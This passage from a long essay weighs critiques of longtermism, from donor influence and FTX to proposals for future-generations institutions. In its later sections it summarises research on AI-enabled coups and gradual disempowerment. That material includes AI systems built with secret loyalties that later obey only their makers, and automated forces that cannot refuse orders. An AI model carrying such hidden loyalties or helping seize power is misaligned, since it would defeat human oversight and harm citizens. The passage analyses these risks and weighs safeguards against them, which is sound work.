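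Beckstead's defenders point out that other things are not equal. He was comparing the effects of saving different people, not their worth, and he was giving money to fight global poverty while he wrote the thesis. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* quotes a note he has since added to the passage, in which he denies that lives in rich countries are "intrinsically more valuable" and says that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. Crary objects that he has not disavowed the reasoning behind the passage.

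The note answers the charge that Beckstead valued some people less than others, but not the worry that the priority for poor countries depends on how much less it costs to save a life there. Suppose that saving a life in a rich country does ten times as much for the future but costs 100 times as much. A donor then does ten times more good per dollar in the poor country. If the rich country were only five times as expensive, it would come first, although its people had no better claim to help and part of their wealth might have come from the poor country's losses. A longtermist can avoid this by giving priority to the worse off or by counting what one country owes another. Beckstead's argument includes neither consideration, and neither follows from the calculation alone.

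### Who pays, and who decides?

Critics can make their case about money and influence without relying on disputed quotations. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* reports an estimate from July 2021 that donors had pledged $46 billion to effective altruism, of which longtermism was a growing part. By May 2022, MacAskill's estimate was $30 billion. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.

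Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another of the largest donors. In 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student, MacAskill advised him to earn a lot of money and give it away. MacAskill later advised FTX's charitable fund, which committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, where he was also an adviser. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

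Crary objects less to the fraud than to what large private foundations do lawfully. They decide what counts as good and reshape public life, yet voters cannot remove them. Tax exemptions make this worse, because the public gives up revenue that it could have spent on its own priorities. She also thinks longtermism flatters its donors. It does not examine the economy that made them rich, and it presents them as saviours of the world rather than as complicit in that economy's injustices.

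The point about accountability is sound, but it applies to every large foundation, including one that paid for trade unions or land reform. The suggestion that donors favour longtermism because it requires so little of them is more specific, and the evidence for it is mixed. The halt to AI research that Yudkowsky demands would cost technology investors a great deal. But Gebru told Truthdig that the AI company Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism. FTX's contribution was an investment rather than a gift, so a leading donor to work on the dangers of AI also stood to profit from building it.

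Similar worries came from inside the field. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, wrote as researchers at the Oxford and Cambridge centres for existential risk. They accept that studying human extinction is vital, but object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they say has dominated the field since Bostrom's early papers. It combines three beliefs:

- **Transhumanism:** technologically enhanced successors could live far better lives than ours.
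- **Total utilitarianism:** the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, so adding happy people improves it.
- **Strong longtermism:** effects on the far future matter most.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold even one of these beliefs. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are a fraction of those. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90 percent of the 760 who replied were men. Most people would also find it strange that, under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear war that kills everyone.

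They grant that an unpopular view may still be true, but they worry that its supporters advise governments and that the advice could be dangerous. If failing to reach advanced technology is a catastrophe, nobody can escape the risks of a dangerous invention by refusing to build it. They find this bias towards building in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which names AI as the greatest risk of the century and recommends research on making it safe, but not a moratorium or democratic control.

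Fear of extinction could also help governments seize emergency powers. During the Cold War, the nuclear threat left the US president alone able to order an attack that would kill millions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what a government could do if some new technology made it easy for anyone to destroy civilisation. It could require everyone to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, which officials would monitor. Bostrom presents this as a response to a hypothetical danger. Cremer and Kemp reply that he published it in a policy journal with a list of policy implications, and that an aspiring autocrat could find it useful there.

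Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to separate the science of extinction from arguments about which futures are best, and to bring in researchers with other values. Citizens' assemblies would consider proposals to reduce risk, which would then need the approval of a wider public. Cremer and Kemp expect diverse groups to make fewer mistakes than small groups of experts, and they expect ordinary voters to reject any plan that sacrifices a billion living people for a slightly better chance of utopia. They note that democracies prevent famines and are less prone to war, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching reforms.

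One of Cremer and Kemp's own examples shows a weakness in this safeguard. They cite the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance in the United States 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, as a dangerous emergency measure, but an elected Congress passed it by large majorities. Citizens' assemblies, which give people time and evidence, might do better than a frightened legislature, but their members would still all be people alive today. Voters have an obvious reason to reject a policy that might kill them, and much less reason to reject one that endangers people born in 300 years. Cremer and Kemp's scheme therefore protects people alive today from longtermists, but gives future people less protection from decisions made now.

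Defenders of work to prevent extinction also reply that it does not depend on techno-utopian beliefs. A one in 1,000 chance of extinction this century means an expected loss of about eight million people alive today, which is reason enough to act even if future people count for nothing. Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral views condemn extinction. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, for instance, objects to the suffering extinction would cause, not to the absence of later generations. But such views support preventing extinction without supporting strong longtermism, and they give no reason to consider a future without posthumans a disaster.

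### If longtermism is true

Chappell holds that a principle's political effects do not show that it is false. If a dictator locked up his opponents in the name of public health, disease would still be worth preventing. Crary can accept this and still call longtermism an ideology, because true beliefs can also protect an unjust order. For example, people can reduce emissions by flying less, but when the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, it directed attention to its customers' habits and away from its own products. But people may need to use such an ideology better rather than reject it, so Crary still needs her separate argument about method to show that longtermists are mistaken.

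Whether longtermism is true matters more to some of the other charges than to others. If the strong form were true, the complaint that it neglects living people would lose most of its force, because the far future would take priority. Under the weak form, living people still have claims of their own, so a movement that ignored them would fail by its own standard. The eugenic ancestry would have no bearing on whether either form is true. Prejudice among longtermists would still do damage, because prejudiced people are poor judges of which futures are worth having.

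The objection to unaccountable donors becomes more serious if choices made this century could fix humanity's course for millions of years. The few people who control the research and advise governments would then have enormous power, and MacAskill's own fear of value lock-in would apply to them. A longtermist could answer that well-informed donors will choose better than the public, but the FTX case does not support this. According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, effective altruists had raised alarms about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before FTX collapsed, and the movement's organisations kept accepting his money.

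## Would longtermist reforms of government and AI change who holds power?

Longtermists who don't want to leave humanity's future to a few donors can try to make governments look after it. Governments together spend more than $25 trillion a year, and they can pass laws, which donors cannot. John and MacAskill (2021), in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, propose four changes that would make governments look further ahead. Other researchers focus on AI, which could allow a few people to run a state without anyone else's cooperation. Anyone who shares Crary's concerns will want to know whether such plans would take power from people who now have too much, or only stop somebody from gaining more.

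### Why governments neglect the future

Elected officials usually plan two to five years ahead. One reason is that the effects of a policy are harder to predict the further off they are. John and MacAskill suggest that officials may have assumed the new coronavirus would behave like SARS and MERS, the diseases they remembered, when they could have made forecasts from its own infection and death rates. Another reason is that people are impatient and favour their family, friends and community, all of whom are alive today.

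Even well-informed, well-meaning politicians work within institutions that discourage long-term planning. Voters reward visible benefits before the next election, budget estimates cover a decade at most, and no government can reliably bind its successors to its promises. John and MacAskill also mention that politicians depend on firms for money, and that firms with short horizons make politicians more short-sighted. Of the many causes they give, this one comes closest to what the critics mean by structure, but most of John and MacAskill's remedies don't address it.

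### Three modest reforms

The first remedy is to give governments better information through in-house research institutes, which would report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. Professional associations, rather than politicians, would choose the researchers. A similar body in the United States, the Office of Technology Assessment, produced 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. One analysis found that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Such an institute can improve decisions considerably, but it doesn't change who makes them.

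Posterity impact statements would extend the environmental assessments that many countries already require. Legislators would have to publish a forecast of the long-run effects of any bill that matters beyond the next two to four years. In the soft version, a forecast of harm would only embarrass them. In the hard version, they might have to pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage, which legislators with rich backers could do more easily.

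John and MacAskill would also let a bill's expected benefits offset its expected costs. A dam that supplied cheap power for a century could then score well even if it flooded the village that had already lost its farmland. A statement could list who gains and who loses, but John and MacAskill do not call for this.

Futures assemblies would do more to change who gets heard. A lottery would select 50 to 250 citizens to serve for about two years on a legislator's salary and advise the government on behalf of future generations. The model is Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016, whose deliberations led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. Citizens chosen by lot can therefore help end a restriction that living people suffer under. But abortion was on the Irish assembly's agenda, whereas a futures assembly would have to speak for people not yet born, and its advice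 would not be binding. Cremer and Kemp's assemblies, by contrast, would let living people judge longtermists' own plans.

### What happened to the commissioners

John and MacAskill start with modest reforms because stronger ones have not lasted. Israel had a Commissioner for Future Generations from 2001 to 2006, and Hungary had one from 2008 to 2012. They conclude that offices with a veto or near-veto are still too partisan to survive a change of government. Two cases are weak evidence for this, and Congress also abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which could only give advice.

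Wales still has the commissioner's post that the Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 established. The office, Future Generations Wales, published its *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* in July 2026. The commissioner can review how public bodies plan ahead and recommend changes, but cannot block a law.

The present commissioner, Derek Walker, also addresses current problems. In *New inequality stats show 'structural failure of action'*, a statement from autumn 2026, he criticised inequality in Wales. His office also published *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*. A public body that speaks for future generations can evidently identify a structural problem in the present. However, Wales is not a test of longtermism, because its law predates the word, which MacAskill coined in 2017, and was not written with the next million years in mind. Walker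 must also rely on others to act on his recommendations.

Longtermists have said less about present inequality when comparing designs. In 2019 John posted *Institutions for Future Generations*, a list of 33 possible reforms. He planned to judge them by their long-run value, political feasibility, risk of being taken over by short-term interests, and symbolic value to the movement. A reform would not rate higher on these criteria simply because it gave poor people more say. A few of the reforms would shift power anyway, such as lowering the voting age or taxing companies for the damage they are expected to do to later generations.

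### An upper house for people not yet born

The most ambitious of the four reforms is a second legislative chamber for future generations. Either house could propose a law, but both would have to pass it. A lottery among eligible voters would fill the upper house, with some seats reserved for experts chosen by a separate lottery. The constitution would give members the single task of setting and meeting measurable long-term targets. They would agree on these targets with an independent research institute and have to cite them whenever they defended a bill.

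John and MacAskill would tie members' pensions to later results. Suppose the house of 2040 sets a target for the number of homes at risk of flooding in 2070. In 2070, officials would compare the result with the target and set the 2040 members' pensions accordingly. Alternatively, the house of 2070 could judge its predecessors directly, knowing that the house of 2100 will judge it in turn. Each house would then have a reason to think about the next one.

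This incentive works only if members believe that the house will still exist in 30 years, and what happened to the commissioners gives them little reason to believe it. It would also affect members unequally. John and MacAskill suggest an age limit so that members live long enough to collect the pension, but other things besides age can shorten a retirement. Future Generations Wales' *In Wales, your postcode could cost you 19 years of healthy life* concerns a gap between places, and a pension that arrives decades later is worth less to a member from a place where people have fewer healthy years.

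Still, this is the only one of the four reforms that would give ordinary people a share of binding power. A cleaner would have the same chance of an ordinary seat as a barrister, and neither would need a party or a donor. But a member who had been through what happened to Young's Sandy could not oppose a housing bill on the grounds that it would make tenants homeless next year, unless the harm showed up in a long-term target. The house could veto higher benefits for the poor if the government meant to borrow the money, just as it could veto a new coal mine. Much would depend on who wrote the targets. John and MacAskill call the scheme speculative and propose a strong constitution to protect both present and future people.

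### Is justice a goal or only a means?

The conflict between helping the poor and helping future generations would be milder if fair institutions also served the future better. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) think fair institutions may do so. They set out institutional longtermism, the view that we should often judge institutions in significant part by their very long-term effects. This view asks less of individuals than other forms of longtermism. A government is much more likely than a single donor to make a difference to a pandemic, and a ministry has no personal obligations to friends that might compete with this work.

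Schmidt and Barrett's case for justice depends on how long bad institutions last. People who benefit from unequal power tend to shape the rules to suit their short-term interests, and those rules then protect their power. Schmidt and Barrett cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe vicious cycles in which an elite that lives by extracting wealth gains political control and uses it to extract more. Many former colonies still struggle with institutions that their colonisers left behind.

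Not all longtermists accept that equality matters much. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that growth is far more important because it compounds. Schmidt and Daan Juijn reply that more equal societies probably have lower emissions and a smaller risk that an elite will capture the state. Schmidt and Barrett admit that the claims about just institutions are speculative, but if the claims are right, a longtermist has good reason to break up entrenched power now, since it might otherwise last for centuries.

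That reason would disappear if an oligarchy turned out to be better at preventing pandemics. Schmidt and Barrett recognise the underlying difficulty. We owe justice to particular people and wrong them if we withhold it, but beneficence, the duty to do good, need not be owed to anyone. Justice may also require the wrongdoer to make amends, in which case a gift from a stranger would not be enough.

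They suggest that we might also have a general duty to promote justice. They call someone who accepts this duty, and who thinks that most of the people we can affect are still to come, a "justice longtermist". This person would treat justice as a goal in its own right, but might still not help the villagers who lost their farmland. Suppose a campaigner can either win back the villagers' land or secure a law that will prevent two similar seizures in the next century. A justice longtermist would choose the law because it prevents more injustice, and the villagers would not get their land back.

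If the general duty is to minimise injustice, it also has the stranger consequence that human extinction would fulfil it completely. Schmidt and Barrett raise this problem and leave it open. A weak longtermist can avoid both results by honouring particular debts first, as Chappell suggested, and accepting that this leaves less for the future.

### Why rulers might stop needing people

Even unjust rulers have always depended on the people they rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence may do more than elections to keep states responsive. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to educate them, and educated citizens tend to demand a say. Their examples are South Korea and Taiwan, autocracies that became democracies after about two generations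 of educating their workers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and their rulers can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

AI could put every government in the position of an oil state. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from the profits they generated, and neglecting schools would cost the treasury little. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while a government falls, but automated forces might do neither. Software could also replace much of the discretion that officials and judges use when they apply rules. All this could happen without anyone planning it. Each ministry or company would replace people because machines were faster and cheaper, and those that held back would fall behind. Governments could keep holding elections but have less reason to respect the results.

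According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI has already sharply cut the money and labour that mass surveillance requires, and authoritarian practices are spreading beyond authoritarian states. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether automated weapons can leave room for disobedience, since human control helped to prevent nuclear war.

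A small group could also seize power deliberately. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey nobody else. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, strategy and weapons design.

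There are reasons for caution about these scenarios. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the assumption, shared by accounts of gradual disempowerment, that technological progress will continue without interruption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain why courts, elections and other means of correction would fail. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain this. They argue, for example, that if the state supported everyone who had lost a job to AI, citizens would depend on the state more than it depended on them, which would make it harder for them to correct its mistakes.

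Not everyone who worries about this is reasoning as a longtermist, though John and MacAskill openly are. Kulveit and colleagues use some of the same vocabulary, calling permanent disempowerment an "existential catastrophe", but their argument would also concern someone who cared only about people alive now. *AI-Enabled Coups* comes from Forethought, a research organisation where MacAskill works, but people can oppose coups without holding any view about the distant future.

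A critic of structural injustice would question Kulveit and colleagues' starting claim that today's economies and states broadly give people what they want. Their example is that consumers in rich areas can reliably buy coffee. In footnotes they grant that the coffee trade has its problems, and they decline to judge whether present systems are just. A coffee picker on low wages has little bargaining power, and even if every safeguard worked, she would only keep what she has.

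### Crary on AI safety and present harms

In her April 2026 talk, Crary objected that work on AI safety deals only with a hypothetical rogue AGI and leaves out what she calls AI ethics, which covers biased algorithms, lost privacy, exploited workers and heavy energy use. She said that people who fear extinction often try to block regulation of these harms, and that longtermists supply the moral argument for doing so. AlgorithmWatch, which studies the social effects of automated systems, is milder in its *Position Paper*. It takes long-term risks seriously but rejects an exclusive focus on AGI. It also thinks longtermism gets outsized resources because longtermism suits Silicon Valley's ambitions.

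Crary's "only" is too strong, because the work on coups and gradual disempowerment is about systems that do exactly what their owners want. In one of her own examples, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency introduced systems that displace expertise and remove people from decisions, which she said shrinks the space for democratic life. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same process on a larger scale. The disagreement is partly about whether to treat this process as a present injustice or as an early sign of a future disaster, and a regulator could act on either description.

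She also doubted that language models would become agents, on the grounds that agency requires the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. As a prediction about what AI can do, this is out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published seven months after her talk, measures how much the company's agents speed up its research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that, without human help, they finish 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They still fail at about three quarters of the harder coding tasks involved in running finished models.

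The political danger does not depend on whether such systems reflect in Crary's sense. A ruler who wants obedient soldiers would prefer agents that cannot ask whether they should shoot.

Most of Crary's case does not depend on her doubts about AGI. Biased AI systems already harm people, and the arrival of AGI would not excuse that harm. Without those doubts, she loses an easy reason to dismiss the long-term risks and has to say how much attention they deserve relative to present ones. But who owns AI agents also matters more as they become more capable. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of research, describes corporate and military power as already intertwined, because states rely on infrastructure that private companies control.

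### Safeguards against new power and old

The proposals for AI differ in how far they would disturb that arrangement.

| Proposal | Effect on new concentrations of power | Effect on existing inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) | Make it harder for a company to plant its own agents in an army | None, since present commanders stay in charge |
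| Access to the best systems for several parties (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) | Stops one group from monopolising them | Small if the other parties are already powerful |
| Human oversight of critical decisions (Kulveit and colleagues) | Keeps people in posts where they can refuse orders | Preserves the present hierarchy |
| Progressive taxes on AI revenue (Kulveit and colleagues) | Slow the growth of the largest fortunes | Move money from owners to others |
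| AI delegates that argue for people's interests (Kulveit and colleagues) | Help citizens keep up with automated institutions | Could help people who cannot afford lawyers |
| Keeping private money out of politics, journalism and education (Crary) | Limits what future fortunes can buy | Reduces the influence of present ones |

The tax and Crary's restriction on private money would do most to change who holds power now, and would therefore meet the most resistance. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look for ways around any rule that costs them a great deal. They warn that a country acting alone could fall behind economically, so they regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps that need international agreement. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Crary concedes that wealth inequality makes her remedy difficult.

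Audits and oversight are easier to defend to people in power, because a general or a president can support them without giving anything up. They are worth having because a coup by machines could prevent every later reform. But they protect the ability of soldiers and officials to refuse an unjust order, which helps only when people use it. In the earlier example, human officials helped the company take the village's farmland instead of refusing.
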